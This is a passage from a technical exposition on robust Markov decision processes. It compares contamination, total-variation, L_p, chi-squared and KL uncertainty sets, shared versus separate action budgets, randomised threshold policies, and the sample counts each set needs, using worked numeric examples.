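*An Efficient Solution to s-Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* partly fixes this problem by forbidding changes to transitions that have probability zero. The spread then covers only the states that the action can reach. Action A can reach only one state, so its spread is zero and it is worth 8, while B is still worth 6.95. This restores the right choice between A and B, but it assumes that the nominal kernel includes every possible transition. Very small positive probabilities can still become negative.

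### Equal radii leave the policy unchanged

The closed form has a more general weakness. If every state-action pair has the same radius, the penalty $\gamma\rho\,\kappa_q(V)$ is the same for every action in every state. Subtracting the same amount everywhere cannot change which action is best. If $W$ contains the optimal values for the nominal kernel, value iteration with the closed form converges to

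$$V^*(s) = W(s) - \frac{\gamma\rho}{1-\gamma}\,\kappa_q(W),$$

and returns the ordinary optimal policy, whatever the radius and whatever the value of $p$. Contamination sets at least shorten the planning horizon, but here even the discount factor stays the same. (As with contamination, this requires the penalty to apply in every state.)

The machine that needs servicing shows how misleading the resulting values can be. With $p=1$ and a radius of 0.2, the set is the TV ball under which a serviced machine was worth 4.14 and an unserviced one 5.19. Value iteration with the closed form keeps the ordinary policy of servicing the machine and gives it a value of −10.8, although no reward in the problem is negative. This happens because the adversary can give a broken machine a negative probability of working again. Never servicing has a higher value under the same formula, −9.2, but value iteration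 misses it, which can happen once the set includes negative probabilities.

When the radius is small enough for every probability to stay valid, the closed form is exact, so the result also applies to the true L_p ball. Planning for the worst case then lowers the guaranteed value but leads to the same actions as ordinary planning. An exact ball with equal radii can change the policy only where a state has too little probability for the adversary to remove the full amount. A has an advantage in the test because it never reaches the best state, which is worth 16.2. If it had at least a 0.071 chance of reaching that state, it would lose the same 1.15 as B.

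The main closed-form experiments measure computing time, so they don't reveal this problem. A practical test would have to check whether the robust policy differs from the ordinary one.

### Unequal radii

As under contamination, the choice can change if some actions have larger radii than others. With $p=2$ and radii of 0.05 for A and 0.1 for B, the closed form subtracts only 0.57 from A, leaving 7.43. B is still worth 6.95, so the planner chooses A. With B's radius at 0.1, it chooses A whenever A's radius is below about 0.091. (The value of 7.43 matches the exact result for a radius of 0.1 only by coincidence.)

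If the radius is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of observations, an action tried four times as often as another has half its radius. The penalty then steers the agent away from actions it has rarely tried, especially when the state values differ widely.

Unequal radii also appear when one budget covers the whole kernel. Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2025) show in *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular L_p Robust Markov Decision Processes* that such a ball is the union of infinitely many sa-rectangular balls, one for each way of dividing the budget. With $p=2$ and a total budget of 0.1, for example, two state-action pairs could have radii of 0.06 and 0.08, since $0.06^2 + 0.08^2 = 0.1^2$. The adversary picks the division that hurts the policy most. Their formula for the loss weights each radius in proportion to how often the policy visits that state-action pair, so the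 adversary has reason to give larger radii to frequently visited pairs.

Finding the worst kernel is usually NP-hard when the uncertainty set links different states. Kumar and colleagues argue that the known hardness proof does not apply to L_p balls, because it needs many linear constraints and an L_p ball has only one limit on the size of the change. But they also assume a radius small enough to keep all probabilities valid. At larger radii, ruling out negative probabilities would add a linear constraint for every transition, so their argument does not cover that case.

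### The test decision under all three sets

With a radius of 0.1 in each set, B keeps its lead under contamination, but A is better under the TV ball and under the exact L_p ball for all three values of $p$. The closed form with equal radii instead keeps B ahead for all three values, because it subtracts the same amount from both actions.

| Set | A | B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal kernel only | 8 | 8.1 | B |
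| Contamination, $R=0.1$ | 7.2 | 7.29 | B |
| TV ball, $\rho=0.1$ | 7.2 | 6.48 | A |
| $L_1$ ball, $\rho=0.1$, exact | 7.6 | 7.29 | A |
| $L_1$ ball, $\rho=0.1$, closed form | 7.19 | 7.29 | B |
| $L_2$ ball, $\rho=0.1$, exact | 7.43 | 6.95 | A |
| $L_2$ ball, $\rho=0.1$, closed form | 6.85 | 6.95 | B |
| $L_2$ ball, $\rho=0.05$ for A and 0.1 for B, closed form | 7.43 | 6.95 | A |
| $L_\infty$ ball, $\rho=0.1$, exact | 7.2 | 6.48 | A |
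| $L_\infty$ ball, $\rho=0.1$, closed form | 6.38 | 6.48 | B |

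## How the policy changes when actions share one uncertainty budget

In the test decision, each action has its own uncertainty ball, so the adversary can make A worse and still do as much damage to B. An s-rectangular set can instead give all the actions in a state one shared budget, which the adversary must divide among them before the agent draws its action. Randomising then helps the agent, because any budget the adversary uses on one action does no harm when the agent draws another.

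Suppose two actions are each worth 10 and the adversary can subtract a total of 2 from their values. If the agent always takes the same action, the adversary subtracts the full 2 from it and the agent gets 8. If the agent tosses a coin, each unit subtracted affects it only half the time, and it gets 9 on average. If the adversary could subtract 2 from each action separately, both would be worth 8, and so would every mixture of them.

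### An example with two treatments

Grand-Clément gives an example in which a stationary policy can guarantee a positive reward only by randomising. Recast as a medical problem, the example has two states, Ill and Well, and a discount factor of 1/2. Each period that the patient is ill, a doctor gives either an injection or a tablet. The injection cures the patient with probability $p$ and the tablet with probability $1-p$, where $p$ can be anything from 0 to 1. A cured patient stays well forever, which gives a reward of 1 per period from the next period on. A cure by tablet also gives an immediate reward of 1. Discounted to the period of treatment, a cure by injection is therefore worth 1 and a cure by tablet 2.

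If the doctor always gives injections, the adversary sets $p=0$ and the patient never recovers. If the doctor always gives tablets, the adversary sets $p=1$, with the same result. Both policies guarantee 0. If the doctor gives an injection with probability $x$ in each period, the value of Ill is

$$\frac{2\,\big[xp + 2(1-x)(1-p)\big]}{1 + xp + (1-x)(1-p)}.$$

For a fixed $x$, this expression is monotonic in $p$, so one of the extreme values of $p$ is always a worst case. The value is $4(1-x)/(2-x)$ when only tablets work and $2x/(1+x)$ when only injections work. Giving more injections lowers the first and raises the second, so the guarantee is highest where they are equal. Setting them equal gives $x^2+2x-2=0$, so $x=\sqrt3-1$, or about 0.73, and the doctor guarantees about 0.85. Injections get the larger share because a cure by injection is worth less.

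With this mixture the value is 0.85 for every $p$, so the adversary gains nothing by changing $p$. If the adversary sets $p$ to about 0.73, both treatments are equally good and the doctor can get no more than 0.85.

If the two cure probabilities can vary separately, the adversary sets both to 0 and the guarantee falls to 0. Randomising cannot help here, because a mixture only averages the separate worst cases.

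Grand-Clément also shows that the number of actions the agent needs to mix in a state is at most one more than the dimension of the uncertainty set for that state. Here $p$ is the only free parameter, so two treatments would be enough even if the doctor had ten whose success depended linearly on $p$. For an L_p ball this limit is uninformative, because the ball generally has at least as many dimensions as there are actions.

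### The threshold policy

An s-rectangular L_p ball of radius $\rho$ limits the combined norm of the changes to all actions' transition probabilities in a state. If the changes for action $a$ have norm $\rho_a$, the adversary must keep $\sum_a \rho_a^p \le \rho^p$. Under the closed form, which allows negative probabilities, the adversary then lowers the value of action $a$ by $\gamma\rho_a\kappa_q(V)$.

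Write $Q_a$ for the nominal value of action $a$, meaning its immediate reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state. Write $\sigma = \gamma\rho\,\kappa_q(V)$ for the total penalty. The adversary can choose any losses whose L_p norm is at most $\sigma$. By Hölder's inequality, the most it can take from a policy $\pi$ is $\sigma\|\pi\|_q$, so the agent's problem is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \Big\{\sum_a \pi_a Q_a - \sigma\|\pi\|_q\Big\}.$$

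*An Efficient Solution to s-Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* solves this for every $p$. The solution is easiest to see from the adversary's side. Lowering the best action stops helping once it is level with the next best, so the adversary brings the top actions down to a common level $x$ and leaves alone any action already below it. The budget runs out when

$$\sum_{a:\,Q_a > x} (Q_a - x)^p = \sigma^p.$$

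This $x$ is both the guarantee and the new value of the state.

The agent's probabilities must give the adversary no reason to divide the budget differently. Lowering action $a$ by a further small amount $\delta$ costs the agent $\pi_a\delta$ on average and adds $p(Q_a-x)^{p-1}\delta$ to the sum above. If the ratio of harm to cost were higher for one action than for another, the adversary would move some of its budget there. The ratios are equal when

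$$\pi_a \propto (Q_a - x)^{p-1} \quad \text{for } Q_a > x, \qquad \pi_a = 0 \ \text{ otherwise.}$$

The agent therefore keeps the actions above the threshold $x$ and weights each by its excess to the power $p-1$.

Suppose three actions are worth 10, 9 and 4, and the total penalty is 2. For $p=2$, the threshold $x$ solves $(10-x)^2+(9-x)^2=4$, which gives $x \approx 8.18$. The first two actions exceed the threshold by 1.82 and 0.82, and dividing each excess by their sum gives probabilities of 0.69 and 0.31.

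| $p$ | Probability of the action worth 10 | Of the action worth 9 | Of the action worth 4 | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 8.5 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0 | 8.18 |
| ∞ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

For $p=1$, the adversary needs the same amount of budget to cause a unit of loss on any action, so the optimal policy gives equal probability to every action above the threshold. For $p=\infty$, the budget limits only the size of the largest change, so the adversary can apply the full budget to every action at once. The set is then sa-rectangular, and the optimal policy takes only the best action.

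The agent mixes actions only when the total penalty is large compared with the differences between their values. If the penalty is no larger than the gap between the two best actions, which is 1 here, the agent takes the best action for every $p$. It uses the action worth 4 only when the penalty exceeds 7.8 for $p=2$, or 11 for $p=1$. By contrast, learning methods that reward entropy give every action some probability. With a temperature of 1, softmax gives these three actions probabilities of 0.73, 0.27 and 0.002.

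A shared budget can therefore change the policy even when every state has the same radius, whereas equal separate budgets leave it unchanged under the closed form. The new policy has a lower value if the nominal kernel is correct. For $p=2$, the mixture has a nominal value of 9.69 instead of 10, so the agent gives up 0.31 to raise its guarantee by 0.18.

The gain from mixing also depends on how the modeller lists the actions. If a state has one action worth 10 and the penalty is 2, the guarantee is 8. If the modeller lists the same action twice under different names, the guarantee rises to 9 for $p=1$ and to 8.59 for $p=2$, although the agent has no new options. This happens because the uncertainty set allows the two copies to have different errors, even though they are the same action and must have the same error. The shared budget also overstates the protection from mixing two similar actions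 if one modelling mistake would affect both.

### Computing the backup

Linking the actions makes finding the worst kernel much slower with a general-purpose solver. *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* estimates that convex optimisation takes time proportional to $|S|^4|A|$ for sa-rectangular sets and $|S|^4|A|^3$ for s-rectangular ones, apart from logarithmic factors, where $|A|$ is the number of actions.

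The threshold makes the closed form much cheaper. For $p=1$, the backup sorts the actions by value and computes

$$\max_k\ \frac{Q_{(1)} + \dots + Q_{(k)} - \sigma}{k},$$

where $Q_{(1)}$ is the highest value, $Q_{(2)}$ the next, and so on. In the example, the candidates are 8 for one action, 8.5 for two and 7 for three. For $p=2$, the method adds actions in the same order and solves a quadratic equation each time. For most other values of $p$, it finds the threshold by binary search between $Q_{(1)}-\sigma$ and $Q_{(1)}$. In the tests in *An Efficient Solution*, with 100 states and 20 actions, value iteration with shared budgets took 1.1 times as long as ordinary value iteration for $p=1$, 2.1 times for $p=2$ and 1.5 times for $p=\infty$. For $p=10$ it took 41 times as long.

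These figures come from the closed form, which can rank actions wrongly because it allows negative probabilities. *Partial Policy Iteration for L1-Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2020) solves the exact problem for $p=1$. Its algorithm also covers shared TV budgets.

The algorithm first computes, for each action separately, how the worst-case value falls as the action's budget grows from zero. At any point the adversary is moving probability from one next state to another, so the value falls linearly until the state losing probability has none left. The value is therefore piecewise linear in the budget, with each segment less steep than the last. If all changes have equal weight, the worst next state always receives the probability, as in a TV ball. With unequal weights, different states can receive it at different stages, and the same state can lose probability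 more than once.

The algorithm then searches for the lowest common level that the adversary can reach within the budget, using each action's segments to look up how much budget that action requires. The segments' endpoints divide the possible levels into intervals, and once the search finds the right interval, simple algebra gives the exact level.

This search finds the value of the state but not the policy, which depends on how steeply each action's value falls at the common level as the adversary uses more of the budget on it. Among the actions brought down to that level, the agent chooses each with probability inversely proportional to its slope, so it relies less on actions whose values the adversary can lower more easily. If the adversary cannot lower the value of one of these actions any further, the agent can take that action every time.

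Suppose A and B from the test decision are two actions in one state and share an $L_1$ budget of 0.1. Each unit of budget moves half a unit of probability, which lowers A by 4 or B by 8.1. The adversary lowers both to about 7.77, using 0.059 of the budget on A and 0.041 on B. The agent chooses A with probability $8.1/(4+8.1)$, or about 0.67, and B with probability 0.33. Under the closed form, the agent would choose A and B with equal probability, because the formula treats A as losing value as fast as B. When the adversary is limited to valid probabilities, that policy guarantees only 7.645, since the adversary would use the whole budget on B.

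With equal weights, such a backup takes only a logarithmic factor longer than an ordinary one. With arbitrary weights, the time bound for one state rises to about $|S|^2|A|\log(|S||A|)$. A general linear-programming method has a worst-case bound of $|S|^{4.5}|A|^{4.5}$. Ho and colleagues compared their methods with a commercial solver on an inventory problem and a finite-state version of CartPole, and found their methods many orders of magnitude faster.

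Part of that speed comes from doing fewer full backups. Value iteration solves the max-min problem in every state at every round, which is slow when the discount factor is close to 1 and many rounds are needed. Partial policy iteration solves it only when improving the policy. Between improvements, the method holds the policy fixed and estimates its robust value. This is easier because the adversary puts its budget wherever the loss, weighted by the action's probability, is greatest.

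The early estimates can be rough because evaluating a poor policy precisely has little benefit, but the permitted error must shrink by more than a factor of $\gamma$ each round. Ho and colleagues prove that the method then converges at least at the rate $\gamma$, as value iteration does. Some simpler versions of policy iteration can cycle forever between policies without finding the best one.

### Are shared budgets less conservative?

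Many papers recommend s-rectangular sets as less conservative than sa-rectangular ones. *An Efficient Solution* calls them "less conservative and hence more desirable", and Ho and colleagues argue that sa-rectangular sets give nature too much power. Whether s-rectangular sets are less conservative depends on the size of the shared budget.

If the total budget equals the budget that each action would otherwise have had, sharing it can raise the guarantee but not lower it, because every kernel that the shared budget allows is also in the sa-rectangular set. For example, with separate penalties of 2, actions worth 10, 9 and 4 have worst cases of 8, 7 and 2, so the guarantee is 8. A shared penalty of 2 raises the guarantee to 8.5 for $p=1$ and 8.18 for $p=2$.

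This gain comes entirely from randomising. Against a deterministic policy, the adversary uses the whole shared budget on the action the agent will take, which has the same effect as giving every action that budget. Every deterministic policy therefore has the same robust value under both sets.

But a shared budget of this size is also a stronger assumption about the model, because it limits the errors in all the actions together to the size previously allowed in one. A planner who thinks every action's probabilities could be wrong by $\rho$ at the same time needs a shared radius of $\rho|A|^{1/p}$, the smallest that contains the whole sa-rectangular set. Clavier, Shi and colleagues use this larger radius in *Near-Optimal Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Lp Norms* and describe it as giving a fair comparison between the two kinds of set.

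With the larger radius, the s-rectangular set can only be more conservative. For three actions and $p=2$, the total penalty rises from 2 to $2\sqrt3$ (about 3.46). The threshold then solves $(10-x)^2+(9-x)^2=12$, and the guarantee falls to about 7.10.

| $p$ | Separate penalties of 2 | Shared penalty of 2 | Shared penalty of $2 \times 3^{1/p}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8.5 | 6.5 |
| 2 | 8 | 8.18 | 7.10 |
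| ∞ | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The guarantee falls because the adversary doesn't have to lower the action worth 4 and can use that action's share of the enlarged budget to lower the two good ones. Adding a fourth action worth 0 would increase the shared penalty to 4 for $p=2$ and reduce the guarantee to 6.72, although the agent would never take the new action. The enlarged budget would give the same guarantee as separate budgets only if all the actions had the same nominal value.

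At some size between these two, sharing does not change the guarantee. For these three actions, that size is a total penalty of 3 for $p=1$ and about 2.24 for $p=2$. The same reversal occurs in the test decision. With separate $L_1$ budgets of 0.1, the agent chooses A and guarantees 7.6. A shared budget of 0.1 raises the guarantee to 7.77, and a shared budget of 0.2 lowers it to 7.50.

The budgets in published tests don't always allow a direct comparison. In CartPole, Ho and colleagues used an $L_1$ budget of 0.1 either per action or per state, so the s-rectangular set was smaller. In the inventory problem they used 0.2 per action or 1.0 per state, which equals the combined budgets of five actions. In a state with more than five actions, neither set contains the other, because the shared budget allows a larger error in one action but not an error of 0.2 in all of them. These tests compared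 computing times, so the difference does not affect their conclusions.

A fairer comparison would give both sets the same probability of containing the true action values, because the statistical guarantee depends on that probability. Suppose the errors in the three action values are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation 1. To contain all three errors with probability 95%, separate penalties must be about 2.39, and a shared penalty with $p=2$ must be about 2.80. The guaranteed value is then 7.61 with separate penalties and 7.59 with a shared one, so sharing gains nothing. If the two best actions were both worth 10, the guaranteed values would be 7.61 and 8.02. In this example, sharing the budget helps only when the best actions are close in value.

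### Objections to randomised policies

Grand-Clément points out that a randomised policy may be hard to explain in fields such as healthcare, because it leaves part of the decision to a random number generator. A doctor would have to tell two patients in the same condition that they are getting different treatments because of a random draw.

One reply is that the threshold policy mixes only treatments whose ranking is uncertain under the model, and never uses one that is clearly worse. Clinical trials also assign treatments at random when doctors don't know which is better. But patients in a trial have agreed to take part, and the trial ends once it has produced an answer. A stationary robust policy keeps randomising for as long as the uncertainty set stays the same, whatever the results so far.

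More seriously, the guarantee is only an average over the random draw. In the example with $p=2$, the mixture guarantees 8.18 on average, but a patient who draws the action worth 9 could still receive only 7 if the whole error affects that action. Always choosing the action worth 10 guarantees every patient an expected value of at least 8. The average is a reasonable aim for a hospital that treats thousands of patients, but less reassuring to a patient treated once.

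With many patients, a fixed rota can replace the random draw. Giving one treatment to 69 of every 100 patients and the other to 31 produces the same average, as long as the rota does not affect how patients respond. The assignment is then predictable, but similar patients still get different treatments.

A policy with memory can sometimes avoid both problems. In the example with injections and tablets, the doctor could give every patient an injection first and tablets from then on. The value of this policy is

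$$p + \frac{2(1-p)^2}{2-p},$$

which is lowest when $p$ is about 0.59. It guarantees 0.83, nearly as much as the 0.85 from randomising, and it treats all patients alike. Trying one treatment and then switching is also much easier to explain. However, this guarantee requires $p$ to stay the same over time. If the adversary could change $p$ between periods, it would make the injection fail first and then the tablets, and the guarantee would be 0. The randomised policy would still guarantee 0.85.

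Randomising relies on the adversary dividing its budget before the agent draws an action. This assumption is more natural when the adversary represents model error, which is already present when the agent acts, than when it represents a competitor who can watch the agent and respond. If a competitor could subtract 2 from whichever action the agent drew, the mixture of 0.69 and 0.31 would be worth 7.69, less than the 8 from always taking the best action.

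A planner who must use a stationary deterministic policy can solve the sa-rectangular problem with the same radius, because such policies have the same robust value whether actions share a budget or have separate ones. The loss from not randomising is 0.18 for the actions worth 10, 9 and 4 with $p=2$, about 0.17 for A and B with a shared $L_1$ budget of 0.1, and the entire guarantee of 0.85 for the doctor choosing between injections and tablets.

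## How much data each uncertainty set requires

The comparisons so far assumed that the nominal kernel was known. A learner has to estimate it from samples, and how many it needs depends on the shape of the uncertainty set. TV balls can require fewer samples than ordinary reinforcement learning, while chi-squared balls can require many more.

Most results assume a generative model, a simulator that can sample a transition from any state-action pair. The learner draws $N$ transitions for each pair and uses the observed frequencies as its nominal kernel. It builds the uncertainty set around this estimate and runs robust value iteration. The sample complexity is the total number of transitions, $N|S||A|$, that the learner needs to find, with high probability, a policy whose robust value is within $\varepsilon$ of the best from every state. Rewards lie between 0 and 1.

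### The benchmark

Without an adversary, the learner needs about

$$\frac{|S||A|}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}$$

samples, ignoring constants and logarithms, as all the counts below do. With $\gamma=0.99$, values can be as high as 100, and an error of $\varepsilon=1$ takes about a million samples per state-action pair.

The cube comes from the way errors accumulate. The sampling error in one backup depends on how much the value of the next state varies, and this error recurs over the $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps that matter. If the next value could vary by the full 100 at every step, the count would grow with $1/(1-\gamma)^4$. It cannot, because the variances of the separate steps add up to the variance of the total reward, which is limited. Write $D$ for the gap between the highest and lowest state values. An inequality in the proof by Shi and colleagues leads to the rule

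$$N \approx \frac{D}{(1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2}.$$

In an ordinary problem $D$ can be as large as $1/(1-\gamma)$, which gives the benchmark.

### Total-variation balls

For a TV ball of radius $\rho$ around each pair's distribution, Shi and colleagues prove that the learner needs about

$$\frac{|S||A|}{(1-\gamma)^2\max\{1-\gamma,\ \rho\}\,\varepsilon^2}$$

samples. If $\rho$ is below $1-\gamma$, this equals the benchmark. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\rho=0.2$, it is one twentieth of the benchmark, or 50,000 samples per pair for an error of 1.

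The count falls because the adversary narrows the range of the robust values. Let $M$ be the highest robust value of any state under a given policy, and $m$ the lowest. Whatever the state and action, the adversary can move $\rho$ of the probability to the worst state. The reward for one step is at most 1, so

$$M \le 1 + \gamma\big[(1-\rho)M + \rho m\big], \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad M-m \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\rho)}.$$

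With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\rho=0.2$, the gap is at most 4.8 instead of 100. A good state is worth less because the adversary soon takes the agent out of it. Putting $D=4.8$ into the rule above gives about 48,000 samples per pair.

Shi and colleagues also prove a lower bound of the same form for small errors. In their hard example, one state gives a reward of 1 at every step, and the agent starts in another state that gives nothing. One action leads to the rewarding state with probability $p$ and the other with a slightly lower probability, and the learner must find out which action is better. They set $p$ just above the radius, so the adversary can remove nearly all of that probability. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\rho=0.2$, raising $p$ from 0.2 to 0.202 adds about 1 to the robust value of the starting state. Telling these two probabilities apart takes roughly 36,000 samples.

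The twentyfold saving reflects how the formulas scale and is not a prediction for any particular problem. The upper bound's proof has a constant of about 2.3 million, and the lower bound's constant is at most 0.00001. The hardest ordinary problem with the same two-state structure has $p$ near 0.003 and takes roughly 100,000 samples, so in this example the adversary reduces the number of samples only about threefold. The saving grows as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

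Earlier work could not settle whether robust problems need more data than ordinary ones or less. The upper bound in *Towards Theoretical Understandings of Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Yang, Zhang and Zhang, 2022) grew with $|S|^2$ and, for small radii, with $1/\rho^2$. It therefore went to infinity as the radius shrank to zero, even though the robust problem becomes the ordinary one in that limit. The paper's lower bound was never above the benchmark, so the amount of data actually needed could have been above or below the benchmark.

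### Contamination sets

For contamination sets, the number of samples needed follows from the equivalence with a smaller discount factor, $\beta=\gamma(1-R)$. A policy's robust value is its ordinary value under $\beta$ plus $\gamma R/(1-\gamma)$ times the lowest such value over all states.

Suppose the learner finds a policy that loses at most $\delta$ in ordinary value from every state. The lowest value then also falls by at most $\delta$, so the total loss in robust value is at most

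$$\delta\Big(1+\frac{\gamma R}{1-\gamma}\Big) = \delta\,\frac{1-\beta}{1-\gamma}.$$

To keep this below $\varepsilon$, the learner needs $\delta = \varepsilon(1-\gamma)/(1-\beta)$. Putting $\beta$ and $\delta$ into the ordinary benchmark gives

$$\frac{|S||A|}{(1-\beta)^3\delta^2} = \frac{|S||A|}{(1-\gamma)^2(1-\beta)\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

Since $1-\beta = 1-\gamma+\gamma R$ is within a factor of two of $\max\{1-\gamma, R\}$, this is the TV count with $R$ in place of $\rho$. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $R=0.2$, the effective horizon falls from 100 steps to 4.8, and the count falls by a factor of about 20 overall. For a fixed error in ordinary value, the count would fall by a factor of about 9,000. But the agent repeatedly returns to the worst state, which multiplies any error in that state's value by about 20. The learner must therefore be about 20 times more precise, which raises the count by a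 factor of about 430.

### Chi-squared balls

Chi-squared balls have the opposite effect. Shi and colleagues proved in 2023 that at a radius of 1 the count grows with $1/(1-\gamma)^4$, which is 100 times the benchmark when $\gamma=0.99$. Their bounds left wide gaps at other radii. Chen and colleagues give sharper ones, which put the number of samples per pair between

$$\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}\Big(1+\frac{\rho}{1-\gamma}\Big) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}\Big(1+\frac{\max\{\sqrt\rho,\rho\}}{1-\gamma}\Big).$$

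The lower bound for a chi-squared ball is never below the benchmark, so the ball never reduces the data required in the worst case. In the test decision, a chi-squared radius of 0.04 and a TV radius of 0.1 let the adversary move the same amount of action B's probability. At these radii and with $\gamma=0.99$, the chi-squared ball needs 5 to 21 times as many samples as the benchmark, while the TV ball needs a tenth as many as the benchmark.

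Rare transitions explain much of the difference. Suppose an action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to a state worth 100 less than its usual next state. Under the nominal kernel, this chance lowers the action's value by 0.01. A chi-squared adversary with radius 1 can raise the probability to about 0.0101 and lower the value by 1.01. If the transition is missing from the learner's sample, the estimated chi-squared ball excludes it, and the learner overlooks the loss of 1.01. The learner needs about 10,000 samples to see the transition once.

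A TV adversary adds the same amount to the probability of the worst state whether or not the sample contains the transition, so missing the transition changes the worst case by only 0.01, as in ordinary learning. Chen and colleagues describe the TV error as approximately linear in the error of the estimated kernel, whereas the chi-squared ball can greatly amplify small errors. A chi-squared ball also doesn't narrow the range of values as a TV ball does, because its adversary cannot send the agent to the worst state from every state.

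### L_p balls

Clavier and colleagues extend the TV result to weighted and unweighted $L_p$ balls. For unweighted norms with a separate budget for each action, the main term in their data requirement is the same as in the TV formula, and a lower bound matches it. The gap between the highest and lowest values again narrows because the adversary can move at least $\rho/2^{1/p}$ of any action's probability to the worst state. With $p=2$, $\rho=0.2$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the gap is at most about 6.7.

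For smooth norms such as $L_2$, however, their upper bound has a second term, because the proof approximates a curved function. For $L_2$ this term is about $|S|/((1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon)$ samples per pair, and it grows more slowly than the main term as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. With 1,000 states, $\gamma=0.99$, $\rho=0.2$ and $\varepsilon=1$, it is 10 million samples, compared with 50,000 for the main term and a million for the benchmark. In this example, the bound falls below the benchmark only when $\varepsilon$ is less than about 0.1, and the main term dominates only below 0.005. The extra term may be a product of the proof and not a real data requirement. TV balls need no such condition on $\varepsilon$, because Clavier and colleagues treat them with a separate argument.

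### Shared budgets

When actions share a budget, the learner has to consider randomised policies, of which there are infinitely many. Yang and colleagues concluded in 2022 that s-rectangular sets need more samples than sa-rectangular ones, because their upper bound for $L_1$ balls grew with $|A|^2$ instead of $|A|$. The extra factor of $|A|$ arose because they required the estimates to be accurate for every randomised policy at once. But they were comparing two upper bounds, neither of which was tight.

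Clavier and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion for L_p balls. Their s-rectangular upper bound is never larger than the sa-rectangular one and can be smaller. If the optimal and learned policies both choose all actions with equal probability, the two bounds are the same. If both policies are deterministic, the radius $\rho$ in the formula becomes $\rho|A|^{1/p}$. With four actions, $p=2$ and $\rho=0.2$, this doubles the radius to 0.4 and halves the number of samples in the bound. The adversary can use its entire budget on the one action the agent takes, which narrows the range of values further.

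This comparison assumes that the shared radius is $\rho|A|^{1/p}$, the larger of the two shared budgets in the previous section. If ten actions instead share a budget the size of the one each would have had separately, the adversary has less power against a policy that mixes them. With $p=2$ and a shared radius of 0.2, the bound is about three times the sa-rectangular one, but still below the ordinary benchmark. Clavier and colleagues prove a lower bound for s-rectangular sets only for $p=\infty$, where the actions effectively do not share a budget. Whether shared budgets reduce the worst-case number of samples for other values of $p$ remains open.

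*Near-Optimal Sample Complexities of Divergence-Based S-Rectangular Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and Si, 2025) reduces the dependence of sample complexity on the numbers of states and actions from $|S|^2|A|^2$ or worse to $|S||A|$. The result covers KL balls and a family of divergence-based sets that includes chi-squared balls. Its motivating example for budgets shared across actions is a shop that orders stock before it knows the demand. The order does not affect demand, but an sa-rectangular adversary could choose low demand after a large order and high demand after a small one.

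The number of samples in their bound is about

$$\frac{|S||A|}{(1-\gamma)^4\,p_{\min}\,\varepsilon^2},$$

where $p_{\min}$ is the smallest positive transition probability in the nominal kernel. If $p_{\min}=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.99$, this is 10,000 times the benchmark. It is only an upper bound, and Li and colleagues claim that it is optimal in $|S|$, $|A|$ and $\varepsilon$, not in the horizon or $p_{\min}$.

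The table compares these counts with the benchmark at $\gamma=0.99$.

| Uncertainty set | Samples, as a multiple of the benchmark |
|---|---|
| Contamination, $R=0.2$ | About 1/20 |
| TV ball, $\rho=0.2$ | About 1/20 |
| $L_2$ ball, $\rho=0.2$, separate budgets, very small $\varepsilon$ | About 1/20 |
| $L_2$ ball, shared budget of $0.2\sqrt{\lvert A\rvert}$, very small $\varepsilon$ | At most about 1/20 |
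| Chi-squared ball, radius 0.04 | Between 5 and 21 |
| Chi-squared ball, radius 1 | About 100 |
| KL ball, shared budget, $p_{\min}=0.01$ | At most 10,000 |

### Average reward

For systems that run indefinitely, such as a warehouse or a power grid, the aim is a high average reward per step. The formulas above then give no finite answer for ordinary learning, because $1/(1-\gamma)$ goes to infinity as $\gamma$ approaches 1. The relevant quantity is the span, the largest difference in total future reward that the starting state can make. For separate TV balls, the argument that narrowed the range of values still works with $\gamma=1$ and limits the span to $1/\rho$, which is 5 for a radius of $\rho=0.2$.

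In *Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Chen and Si (2026) prove bounds for KL, TV and other balls, with separate or shared budgets. Their learner needs about $|S||A|\,K^2/(p_{\min}^2\varepsilon^2)$ samples to find a good policy, where $K$ is the span and $\varepsilon$ is now an error in reward per step. Estimating the best average reward without finding the policy takes fewer samples by a factor of $1/p_{\min}$. Most earlier results required every policy to keep mixing the states. For KL balls, the new result requires only that some policy leads from any state to any other, apart from states that the system eventually leaves for good, and that the radius is small enough to preserve this. For TV balls, any positive radius works because the adversary can connect the states.

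### What the saving buys

Clavier and colleagues present the smaller sample count as a practical reason to use robust methods, saying that using them "leads to better data efficiency". This is true of the robust problem, but a sample large enough to find a policy with a good robust value may be too small to find one with a good nominal value.

When the TV radius is 1, its maximum, the adversary can send the agent to the worst state after every action. The transition probabilities then no longer matter, so the learner needs no data and takes the action with the highest immediate reward. That policy is optimal for the robust problem but may perform very poorly under the nominal kernel.

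The same thing happens at smaller radii. In the servicing example, the robust policy stops servicing the machine and loses value under the nominal kernel. More data would not recover this loss, because the learner has already found the optimal robust policy.

An error of 1 is also a looser standard when all the values lie within 4.8 of each other than when they range over 100. If the learner must instead come within 1% of the range, ordinary learning with $\gamma=0.99$ still takes about a million samples per pair. With a TV radius of 0.2, the permitted error falls to 0.048 and the count rises to about 20 million. The robust problem then needs about twenty times as much data as the ordinary one, whereas it needs about a twentieth as much when the permitted error is 1 for both.

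### Learning without a simulator

All these counts assume that the learner can sample every state-action pair equally often. Shi and colleagues show that with recorded data, $1/\mu$ replaces $|S||A|$ in the bounds, where $\mu$ is the fraction of the records made up by the rarest pair. With 10,000 pairs, the bound is unchanged if all pairs appear equally often, but it rises a hundredfold if the rarest makes up only a millionth of the records.

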